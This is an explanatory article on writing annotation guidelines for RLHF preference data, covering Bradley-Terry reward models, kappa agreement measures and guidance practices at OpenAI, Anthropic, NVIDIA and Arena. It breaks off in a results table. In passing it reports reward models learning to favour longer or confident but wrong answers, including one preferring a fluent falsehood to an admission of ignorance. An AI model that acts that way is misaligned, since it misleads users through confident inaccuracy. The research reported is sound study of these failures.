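# Guiding human annotators to make reliable preference comparisons across many domains

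## What annotators compare and how their reliability is measured

In preference annotation, people judge which of two texts is better, and developers use those judgments to train or test AI systems. The judgments supply the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune a language model toward the kind of answer people choose. Developers use preference annotation when no program can check an answer. A program can test whether code works, for example, but no comparable test exists for a poem about a goldfish. Lambert uses a pair of goldfish poems as an example in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, and points out that people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

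Annotators are the people who make the judgments, and each judgment is a pairwise comparison. They follow a guideline, the written instructions on what to judge and how. Writing a guideline for Python code is manageable because programmers agree on much of what makes code decent. Writing one that also covers contract law and medical advice is harder, and nobody has shown how to do it while keeping the judgments reliable.

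### From one choice to a reward model

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, prints two comparisons in full. In one, the user has a presentation due the next afternoon and asks when to set aside time to finish it. Response A proposes two work sessions that day, a run-through in the evening and a short buffer the next morning for technical checks. The same language model wrote Response B, but this time the researchers had given it nine remembered facts about the user, including that the user works best around noon. Response B puts the main session at 12:00 to 2:00 and a shorter one at 4:30. The participant, whom the remembered facts described, chose "A much better" and left the explanation box empty.

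The record shows which response the participant preferred and how strongly, but not why. A may have won because of the buffer the next morning, because it was longer and had more headings, or because the participant did not care to hear about noon. Anyone who trains a model on this comparison has to do so without knowing the reason.

The guideline in that study was two sentences long. The researchers told participants that the responses differed in their use of memory and that they should judge only by which one they would prefer to receive. Other guidelines run to many pages. Lambert notes that people outside the laboratories normally never see them. An early exception was OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, which explained at length how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) wrote guidelines of intermediate length in *CritiQ*,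 listing good and bad features for comparing code, mathematics and logical text.

The answer scale is a second design choice. The participant with the presentation had five options, with "about the same" in the middle. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, used six grades of preference and no tie, plus an option to reject both responses as invalid. Leaving out ties forces annotators who see no difference to invent one, but including them gives annotators an easy way out of hard comparisons, and people differ widely in how often they take it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators never declared a tie while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties also agreed less with the group, which the researchers took as a sign that too many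 ties hide real differences in quality. They may be right, but the same correlation could appear if those annotators were more candid about close calls.

Ties can occur even without a tie option. Wang and colleagues average three annotators' scores for each pair and round to the nearest whole number, and some pairs come out at zero because the annotators leaned opposite ways. They publish those pairs but leave them out when they train a model on the data. The memory study dropped more data. Of the 821 judgments that passed its quality checks, 148 were ties, and the researchers built and tested their model on only 291 pairs with a clear preference.

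What they train in both cases is a reward model, a model that learns from comparisons to give any text a quality score. The usual recipe goes back to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, the Bradley-Terry model rests on the assumption that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. In the form now standard, the chance that text A beats text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

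P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of two points about 88%, and a gap of three about 95%. The scores have no natural zero, so adding ten points to every text's score doesn't change any prediction.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from recorded comparisons, so nobody has to rate how good a text is in absolute terms. The model starts with more or less arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the training program computes the probability that the current scores assign to the annotator's choice, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the annotator chose A and A is already one point ahead, the penalty is about 0.31; if A is one point behind, it is about 1.31. The program then adjusts the model to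 reduce the total penalty over thousands of pairs, which raises the scores of chosen texts and lowers those of rejected texts.

The Bradley-Terry formula leaves no probability for a tie, since A's and B's chances of winning add up to one. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reviews ways to allow for ties. The simplest counts a tie as half a win for each side. Rao and Kupper proposed a more principled method in 1967, in which the judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two texts is too small to tell them apart, meaning it falls below a set threshold. With a threshold of half a point, two texts of equal score would tie about 24% of the time. With a threshold of zero, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

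Under this arithmetic, if 73 of 100 annotators prefer text A, the best-fitting gap between the two texts' scores is about one point. If the annotators split evenly, the gap is zero, whether the texts are equally good or the annotators were judging different things. The fitted scores can't distinguish these two cases, which is the main reason developers need to measure how reliable the choices are before training on them.

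Once trained, the reward model can score text that no annotator has seen. In RLHF, developers tune a language model to produce answers with higher scores. Guo and colleagues instead used their scorer to pick the better documents from a large collection to train a language model. In both uses, a modest number of human choices influences a large amount of text. Guo and colleagues started from 25 to 30 human comparisons in each domain.

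### Agreement between annotators

Reliability is the degree to which the same comparison gets the same answer again, whether from another annotator or from the same one later. The first kind goes by the name of inter-annotator agreement, and its simplest measure is a raw percentage: two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, give the same answer on 80, and so agree 80% of the time. The trouble is that people who answer at random also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

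kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each chose answers at random, in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two annotators each choose A half the time. By chance they would both choose A on 25% of pairs and both choose B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. With 80% observed agreement, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. If each instead chooses A 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and the same 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

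The value is negative, even though the two annotators agree on 80 of 100 pairs, because they never agree on B. Each chose B ten times, so they can reach 80 agreements only if both chose A on 80 pairs and both chose B on none. Whenever one chose B, the other chose A. If the B cases are the ones that matter, the annotators' overall agreement is not useful.

Annotators can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa of 0, as happened in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026). *PairPref* tests whether chatbots know when to set aside a user's remembered preference. Each test item pairs a situation in which the preference should guide the answer with one in which it should not. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 items and judged, among other things, whether only the situation changed between the two halves of each item. One annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed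 on 99.5% of items. Kappa was exactly 0 because, given how often each annotator accepted items, the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. The annotators were giving yes-or-no verdicts rather than choosing between texts, but kappa is calculated the same way. The chance figures in the table are calculated from the published counts or, for the last two rows, from the published agreement and kappa.

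| Judgment | Source | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, each chosen half the time | worked example | 80% | 50% | 0.6 |
| A or B, A chosen 90% of the time | worked example | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |
| Is the item properly controlled? | Lu and colleagues | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | Lu and colleagues | 97.75% | 97.77% | −0.010 |
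| Does the preference apply here? | Lu and colleagues | 99.25% | about 50% | 0.985 |
| Is this reply acceptable? | Lu and colleagues | 87.72% | about 55% | 0.728 |

Lu and colleagues also asked whether the remembered preference was still valid. Both annotators said yes all 400 times, so chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero. Of the four questions in the table, the one about acceptable replies ranks last on raw agreement but second on kappa, and both rankings are correct. With only one rejected item in 200, a kappa near zero does not show that the annotators were careless, because there were too few rejections to measure agreement on them. For the same reason, the 99.5% raw agreement is no evidence that they would recognize a bad item.

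This problem is usually milder when annotators compare texts. Which text appears as A is arbitrary, so a careful annotator should choose A about half the time, and kappa then tracks raw agreement. Wang and colleagues checked this and found an average preference very close to zero on their scale from −3 to 3. They measured reliability with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more heavily than one between two mild preferences. It was 0.89 over the whole dataset, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general subjects.

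This figure describes only the data left after filtering, so it is weak evidence that general subjects are no harder to judge than code. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed most, and they discarded pairs where even those three were more than two points apart. They list this filtering among the causes of the high value. A kappa from filtered data describes the finished dataset much better than it measures how often annotators who followed the guideline reached the same answer.

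### Consistency over time, and validity

Researchers show annotators the same pair again after a delay to test whether they give the same answer, which agreement between annotators does not directly measure. In the memory study, ten participants came back after three days and preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones (74% versus 59%). The sample is small, but the results suggest a sensible limit on expected agreement between annotators, since two people should not be expected to agree more often than one person agrees with herself.

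Both of these are forms of reliability. Validity is a different property: how well a judgment measures the quality it is meant to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The annotator who reads it as "informative" may do so on every pair, today and in a month, and so be very consistent while measuring something other than what the developers intended. Repeating the comparison will never reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators how they interpret the criteria (the stated respects in which a text can be better or worse), or testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item.

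A whole team of annotators can make the same mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions two common mistakes, favoring a longer response because it seems more helpful and rewarding a confident tone even though the answer is wrong. If everyone on the project favors the longer text, agreement and kappa will be high, and the reward model will learn to favor longer responses.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the guideline was for. When the memory study fitted a model to its clear preferences, the difference in the number of headings and the relative length of the responses had the largest weights, ahead of anything to do with memory. The researchers had asked people which response they would prefer to receive, and if people like headings, the judgments are valid answers to that question. If they had asked which response gave the sounder advice, the same judgments would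 be suspect. Assessing validity requires first saying what the comparison is supposed to capture, and that gets harder as the range of subjects widens.

### Domains, guardrails and the open problem

A domain is a body of material with its own standards of quality or harm, such as Python code, contract law or medical advice. For example, Wang and colleagues asked their code annotators to check whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style, and asked their multilingual annotators to mark down responses in the wrong language. Neither instruction would help much in comparing two cover letters. In this literature, "general" material tends to be whatever is left after the well-described domains have been assigned to specialists. It made up 46% of the NVIDIA dataset, and it has no single set of standards.

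Harm also varies by domain, which brings in a second kind of model, the guardrail. It checks the inputs or outputs of another AI system and flags what a safety policy forbids. Most guardrails learn from category labels, typically "safe" and "unsafe", attached to one text at a time, rather than from comparisons. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail trained on human labels of this kind for both prompts and responses, with a commercial language model labeling the type of harm. *GSPR* (2025) samples up to 3,000 safe and 3,000 unsafe examples from each of its source datasets. *DT-Guard* (2026) adds a third label, "borderline", for ambiguous content, and applies it to about 45,000 of its 812,000 training examples.

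Comparisons enter safety training mostly through preference datasets and the reward models that developers build from them. Lambert points out that a typical reward model combines harmlessness with helpfulness, honesty, tone and length in a single number. How much the model learns about harm depends on what the annotators saw. Wang and colleagues, for instance, filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotation began. Such a model is also hard to use as a guardrail because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Comparisons alone can establish that one answer is worse than another, but they cannot fix the point at which an answer becomes unacceptable, as a safety label must.

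The open problem comes from work on selecting training text. Guo and colleagues tested their method on code, mathematics and logic, with three annotators for each domain, all co-authors of the paper. They kept only the test pairs on which all three agreed, which left 193 for code, 70 for mathematics and 134 for logic. The method worked well under these favorable conditions. In their limitations section, they write that "the challenge of guiding annotators to provide quality comparisons in general domains remains open", and add that human bias cannot be removed entirely because what counts as high-quality data is inherently subjective.

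They were not writing about safety. We infer that the same difficulty affects guardrails because people who label text as safe or unsafe also work from written instructions, on material whose standards vary by domain.

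## The view that developers should write the standard and annotators should apply it

When annotators interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, the most direct remedy is for developers to define it first. Developers write down what counts as better, rank the criteria in case they conflict, decide the difficult cases they can foresee, and test annotators against the developers' own answers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this the prescriptive approach, in contrast to a descriptive approach in which annotators use their own judgment.

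The argument for this view is that developers use the judgments to train reward models, and a model trained on a mixture of private standards learns some average of them. That average may match nobody's idea of a good answer, and a developer who dislikes the result has no obvious way to fix it. A written standard also lets the developer check individual judgments. If the guideline puts accuracy above style and an annotator picks the more stylish of two answers despite a factual error in it, the developer can show her why that is a mistake. Without the guideline, it is only a difference in taste. The argument is even stronger for guardrails, because a guardrail enforces somebody's safety policy, and an annotator's own opinion of what is harmful matters little if the policy defines harm differently.

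### OpenAI's practice in 2020 and 2022

In earlier work on training language models from human feedback, annotators rated the model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) aimed to close that gap for summaries of Reddit posts. They defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good, and hired annotators because they lacked the time to make all the comparisons. According to OpenAI's account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they hired about 80 contractors at an hourly wage.

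The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. They then drafted instructions for a larger group. The guideline listed six criteria in rough order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. It gave no firm rules for trading one against another, and the researchers expected annotators to learn how to do this through practice and feedback. During paid training, new annotators judged a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. In the main phase, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might miss. They could take hard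 cases to a shared chat room, office hours or occasionally a video call.

On one subset of the comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers on which summary was better 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors were two and four points, so the difference could be due to chance, and the annotators applied the standard about as consistently as the people who wrote it. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. After they discussed the pairs, agreement rose to about 95%.

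That jump suggests that people who share a definition can resolve most of their disagreements, although some may have given way to a colleague. It also suggests that the written criteria did not settle these pairs, since the people who wrote the criteria had to discuss the pairs to reach agreement. Stiennon and colleagues also tried selecting annotators more strictly, but leaving out those who agreed with them least did not improve the reward model. They had already dismissed the weakest performers by then, so the test covers only a narrow range of skill.

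Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their prompts were much more varied, covering stories, brainstorming, chat and factual questions, and some were on sensitive topics. Candidates for the team of about 40 contractors took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers. The researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task, and also graded the candidates' own replies to delicate prompts.

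Under the guideline for the final evaluations, annotators were to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. They could reverse the order if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This short rule applies to many tasks, but annotators must still decide what counts as "much", "slightly" and "high-stakes".

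When collecting the training data, however, the same researchers had told annotators to put helpfulness first. An annotator who followed the instructions perfectly in both phases could therefore give opposite answers to the same pair. Supporters of written standards consider this an advantage because anyone who reads the two guidelines can see the reversal and account for it.

Ouyang and colleagues amended the instructions throughout the project, including those for safety labels. At first they asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. Annotators can answer these from the text, but the labels miss harms that the questions don't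 cover.

The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This result does not support the idea that screening makes annotators agree with each other. Screening could still be useful, since it was meant to find people who agreed with the researchers and noticed harmful content. People who notice more may also find more to disagree about.

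### A guideline for comparing research reports

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, published a much more detailed guideline. Their 16 annotators, all with at least a master's degree, compared long reports that AI systems had compiled from web searches on subjects ranging from law to daily life. Before starting, each annotator judged 20 practice pairs for which the researchers had agreed on answers after long discussion. Annotators had to match at least 80% of those answers and then go through a debriefing with the lead annotator. For each real pair they followed a fixed order:

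1. Read the query and note what it calls for, including sub-questions, scope, audience and format.
2. Read the first report in full and then the second, without comparing them yet.
3. Read both again side by side and compare them on four dimensions.
4. Choose one report, with no ties allowed, and write one to three sentences giving the main reason.

The four dimensions are alignment with the query, usefulness, completeness and coherence. The guideline lists good and bad signs for each. For example, concrete facts and checkable citations count toward usefulness, and padding counts against it. Lv and colleagues also warned annotators not to reward length, headings or the number of citations. Annotators could add a low, medium or high confidence rating, which the researchers used only to select doubtful pairs for another round. The researchers used the written reasons for auditing, not for training.

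Lv and colleagues set no weights for the four dimensions because they wanted the data to capture how people trade one quality against another. But they also told annotators to follow a fixed order of priority, from alignment down to coherence, whenever the dimensions favored different reports, which are the only cases where a trade-off arises. An annotator who followed this order strictly would record the researchers' priorities instead of her own, and there is no way to tell from the data how many did.

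The checks continued after training. One pair in twenty had a known answer, and an annotator who fell below 80% on these had to stop and retrain. At least three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. Even so, two annotators agreed on only 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.428.

These figures are less disappointing than they look beside the 80% threshold. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time. Two annotators then agree 68% of the time, either because both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or because both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2). On the same assumptions, agreement of 71.4% implies that annotators are right about 83% of the time. The researchers had also made the task hard by discarding weak reports and keeping the two best for each query. The calculation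 assumes that a right answer exists, which is easier to believe for some topics than for others. Under the same guideline, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts.

In the table below, the kappas marked "about" come from the raw percentages, on the assumption that annotators choose each answer half the time.

| Source | Whose answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
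|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | annotators and researchers | 77% | about 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 73% | about 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | annotators with each other, training data | 72% | about 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | screened annotators with each other | 72.6% | about 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3% | about 0.55 |
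| Lv and colleagues | trained annotators with each other | 71.4% | 0.428 |

Agreement was lowest under the longest guideline, but that guideline was also applied to the longest texts, so the table doesn't show whether detail helps. It does suggest that in careful, well-funded projects, two annotators will disagree about overall preference on roughly a quarter of the pairs.

### Strength of preference and written reasons

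Recording only which response an annotator chose discards how strongly she preferred it and why. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) recorded both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a forerunner of the NVIDIA dataset described earlier. Their guideline ranks four criteria: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity, and it ties each grade of preference to them. "Slightly better" is for pairs that do not differ in correctness or in following instructions, and "much better" is for pairs in which only one answer is correct. If two responses seem equal in every other way, the annotator should prefer the shorter one.

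That last rule shows how a guideline can raise agreement without improving judgment. Two annotators who see no difference between the responses will now both choose the shorter one, and their choice will be recorded as a preference. A reward model trained on that data learns to score shorter responses higher, even though the annotators had no preference and were only following the rule.

With all these definitions in place, the weighted kappa of the raw judgments was 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues filtered the judgments, much as they later did for the larger dataset, so filtering accounts for the entire rise.

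Recording preference strength seems to have been worth the effort. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model by multiplying the usual Bradley-Terry penalty by the strength of the preference, so that a mistake on a "much better" pair counted three times as much as one on a "slightly better" pair. The model picked the better response in 92.7% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 91.5% with the ordinary penalty. A second method, which required a larger score gap for stronger preferences, brought no gain.

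The written reasons were less useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained some models to write a justification and then name the better response. Accuracy was 88.1% with full justifications, compared with 90.0% for a model of the same type that learned only to name the better response.

Annotators' written reasons may still help people find faults in the data. For example, some annotators wrote that the two responses were equal, which the scale did not let them choose. When a language model sorted the justifications by topic, 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% discussed correctness, and 5.9% mentioned tone, such as friendliness. Wang and colleagues credit their instructions for this focus on substance. But annotators who have just read a ranked list of criteria know which reasons their employer expects, so they may cite correctness after choosing the friendlier answer.

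*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally don't record which guideline they relied on for each item, and proposes that they do so every time. Developers could then see which guidelines annotators use often, which they never use, and where two people applied different guidelines to the same text.

### Time, unforeseen cases and changing criteria

Lv and colleagues encouraged annotators to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and had any judgment made in under three minutes redone. At 10 to 15 minutes each, three judgments on all 5,651 of their pairs would take about 2,800 to 4,200 hours, not counting practice rounds or repeats. Stiennon and colleagues also had to choose between spending more effort on each pair and covering more pairs. They found that the majority choice of three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a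 single annotator, but they usually collected one judgment per pair so they could cover more pairs.

Annotators also have to interpret long guidelines. The HelpSteer2 guideline reserves "better" for cases in which one response is clearly superior, and illustrates the grade with two short answers on the benefits of renewable energy. According to the sample explanation, the answers take slightly different angles, and one "could consider" the first to be better because of some additional information. An annotator could reasonably read that as "slightly better". Even the example chosen to illustrate the rule is doubtful, so annotators will meet many more doubtful cases in ordinary material.

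A subtler objection is that people work out what they value by looking at examples, so a standard fixed in advance will go out of date as annotation proceeds. Stiennon and colleagues worried about this "labeler drift". In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from an early model and summaries by people, and tracked how often annotators preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant. This is only mildly reassuring, because opposite shifts by different annotators could cancel out and the task was narrow. There is clearer evidence that developers' criteria change. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions partly because they had come to understand better what they wanted to measure. Developers can revise a written standard to reflect such changes, but unless they record which version each judgment was based on, the dataset will mix judgments made under different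 standards without distinguishing them.

### Experiments that vary the instructions

None of these projects gave some annotators a long guideline and others a short one, so their results cannot separate the effect of the guideline from the effects of the training, the pay and the chat room. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the instructions, but it used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, instead of human annotators. The researchers gave the model six different prompts for scoring responses, built a set of training pairs from each prompt's scores, trained a smaller model on each set and averaged its results over five benchmarks.

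| Instructions to the scoring model | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Score one response, no guideline | 43.45 |
| Score two together, no guideline | 41.47 |
| Two together, general guideline | 41.30 |
| Two together, explanation required | 41.75 |
| Two together, general guideline and explanation | 41.23 |
| Two together, fine-grained guideline and explanation | 40.33 |

The simplest prompt beat the most elaborate by 3.12 points, and He and colleagues conclude that complicated annotation schemes may add noise. But nearly two of those points come from the difference between scoring one response and scoring two together, with no guideline in either case. Replacing the general guideline with a fine-grained one lowered performance by 0.9 points. Language models wrote the fine-grained guidelines, so this drop may reflect poor checklists rather than the level of detail.

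The result gives developers who use language models as annotators a good reason to test a guideline before adding it, but it applies poorly to human annotators. Llama had already been trained on preferences before the experiment, so its standard for a good answer was fairly settled, whereas newly hired people bring many different standards. People can also practice, receive corrections and ask what a rule means. And He and colleagues measured how well the trained model performed, not whether two annotators gave the same answer.

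The best evidence on human annotators comes from hate speech labeling. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* reports an experiment in which one group of annotators said whether they personally found each post hateful, while a second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the first group and 0.78 in the second. It was 0.15 in a control group given little instruction, which suggests that the detailed guidelines caused most of the difference.

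That is a large effect, and it supports the prescriptive view's central claim that a written standard can bring people with different opinions to the same answer. However, the annotators were judging single posts against a definition rather than choosing between two texts. Deciding whether a post meets a list of conditions is a narrower task than deciding which of two reports is better overall, which may be why the kappa of 0.78 is so far above those for long reports and chatbot answers. Safety labeling is more like the hate speech task, so detailed guidelines will probably do more for guardrail data than for general preference data, at least where the policy can define the harm in advance.

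A guideline for general material would also have to keep working when the subject changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) comes closest to testing this, although its participants judged sequences of actions rather than texts. The researchers tried to make people choose according to a stated rule, which favored either the sequence that collects more reward or the one that falls less short of the best possible choices. They showed some participants the relevant calculation for each sequence, trained others to follow the rule, and reworded the question for others. Rewording the question brought choices closer to the intended rule, but the effect was statistically significant only for some combinations of rule and setting.

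In a follow-up experiment, participants learned a rule and were then asked to apply it in a new domain, where their choices no longer followed either rule. The researchers suspect that the procedure tired people out. If they are right, shorter sessions might fix the problem. If the training failed to carry over, developers would have to teach the standard again in every domain, with new examples and practice pairs. OpenAI's researchers did a little of this in 2020 when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. They wrote separate instructions and told annotators, among other changes, to care less about how smoothly the sentences read.

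## The view that annotators should judge freely and the criteria be inferred afterwards

Developers could avoid rewriting instructions for each kind of text by asking annotators only which of two texts is better and inferring the criteria from their choices. On this view, the comparisons provide evidence of what people value, which developers would have to guess if they wrote the guidelines first.

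The main argument is that people recognize quality they cannot describe. An editor may see at once that one opening paragraph works and another doesn't, but explain poorly why. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to be most useful where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". A guideline captures only the part of such an intuition that its author managed to put into words, so annotators who follow it closely will miss whatever the author overlooked.

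Some evidence suggests that people who write criteria in advance miss things. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) drew new criteria from comparisons of a model's responses during training, and this improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written criteria alone. Part of the gain may come from addressing flaws that appeared only during training, which nobody could have foreseen when writing the criteria. But someone writing a guideline for general subject matter faces much the same problem.

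Light instructions are also easy to extend to new domains. "Which answer is better?" works as well for a cover letter as for a contract, and nobody has to write new examples or practice pairs.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A worker held an open-ended conversation with a language model, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking from them.

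They also selected workers differently from OpenAI. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would be good judges of responses, so they spot-checked the writing instead of comparing workers' choices with their own. They concentrated on the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The project collected roughly 160,000 comparisons.

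When Bai and colleagues later judged about 320 of these comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which they call poor. That corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.26 if each answer is equally likely. Stiennon and colleagues reported 77% agreement. The difference doesn't show how much the light instructions mattered, because judging an open-ended conversation is different from judging a summary of a Reddit post. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

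Even so, the largest reward model trained on these choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One would expect this if many of the workers' errors were random. If workers choose the better text 75% of the time and their errors are random, the better text still gets the higher score, but by a smaller margin than if they were right 95% of the time. With enough comparisons, a developer can tolerate a lot of random error.

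Errors that workers share do not cancel in this way. Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, though these are among the easiest falsehoods to check. Their reward model had a similar weakness. In one test item about US presidential elections, it strongly preferred a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors to a response that admitted not knowing the answer. The researchers had written both responses themselves, so the item was unlike the model's training data, but the model's three most confident mistakes on that test all followed this pattern.

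Bai and colleagues did divide the task, collecting judgments of helpfulness and harm separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%). They also agreed more often with the researchers. Annotators may therefore not need definitions, but they seem to need a question that doesn't ask them to weigh two conflicting qualities at once. Somebody has to choose those qualities before annotation starts, so even light instructions contain some of the developers' standard.

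### Votes by ordinary users

People who use AI systems for their own purposes are an obvious source of judgments made without set criteria, since they know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt. Arena runs a service in which a user describes a website, two unnamed models each build a version, and the user votes for the version she prefers. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) assembled a dataset of 6,858 such votes from July 2026 and released 6,390 of them. The votes cover seven categories, including games, simulations and brand sites.

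The users had no guideline, so the researchers controlled quality by filtering. They removed:

- ties
- sites not built with React, a common toolkit for web interfaces
- pairs in which either site failed to build
- pairs whose code differed by less than 5% of characters
- votes by users who spent less than a minute or more than ten minutes on the sites
- votes from the European Union, the United Kingdom, four other European countries and unknown locations

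They also removed personal information. The time limit is a check that users had a chance to look at both sites, but users decide for themselves what to look for. Half of the users in the final set took more than about three minutes to vote.

Filters of this kind also limit which criteria anyone can infer. Every site in the data builds successfully, so nobody can infer from the votes that people dislike sites that don't. When Chi and colleagues used a reward model trained on earlier votes to train a model that writes websites, they therefore had to add penalties by hand for sites that failed to build or display, even though any user would have given them that criterion.

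Users' votes evidently depended partly on how the sites behaved, which a guideline about code quality would probably have missed. One language model predicted the user's vote 65.6% of the time when it read the code of both sites, and 69.1% of the time when it also had a record of another AI system clicking through them. These records did not help a second judge model, but they did help a reward model trained on about 20,000 earlier votes, most clearly for simulations and games.

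Even the best of these models failed to predict about three votes in ten. Some of those users may have been careless, and others may have had unusual tastes or noticed something the models could not detect. Each comparison has only one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify the careless users without checking any individual vote. They have two different models answer each prompt, one of them stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answers more often, while users who click at random should choose them about half the time. Cai and Li express this as a formula:

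P(user prefers the stronger model) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often fully attentive people prefer the stronger model, and attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive user 62%, and a user who clicks at random 50%. Nobody can observe attentiveness directly, so an algorithm estimates it. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, estimates each user's attentiveness from her votes, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

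Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each, using a reward model to supply the attentive choices. They then trained a language model on the votes, with and without filtering. The last three columns of the table show how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model.

| Models answering the prompts | μ | All votes | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
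|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

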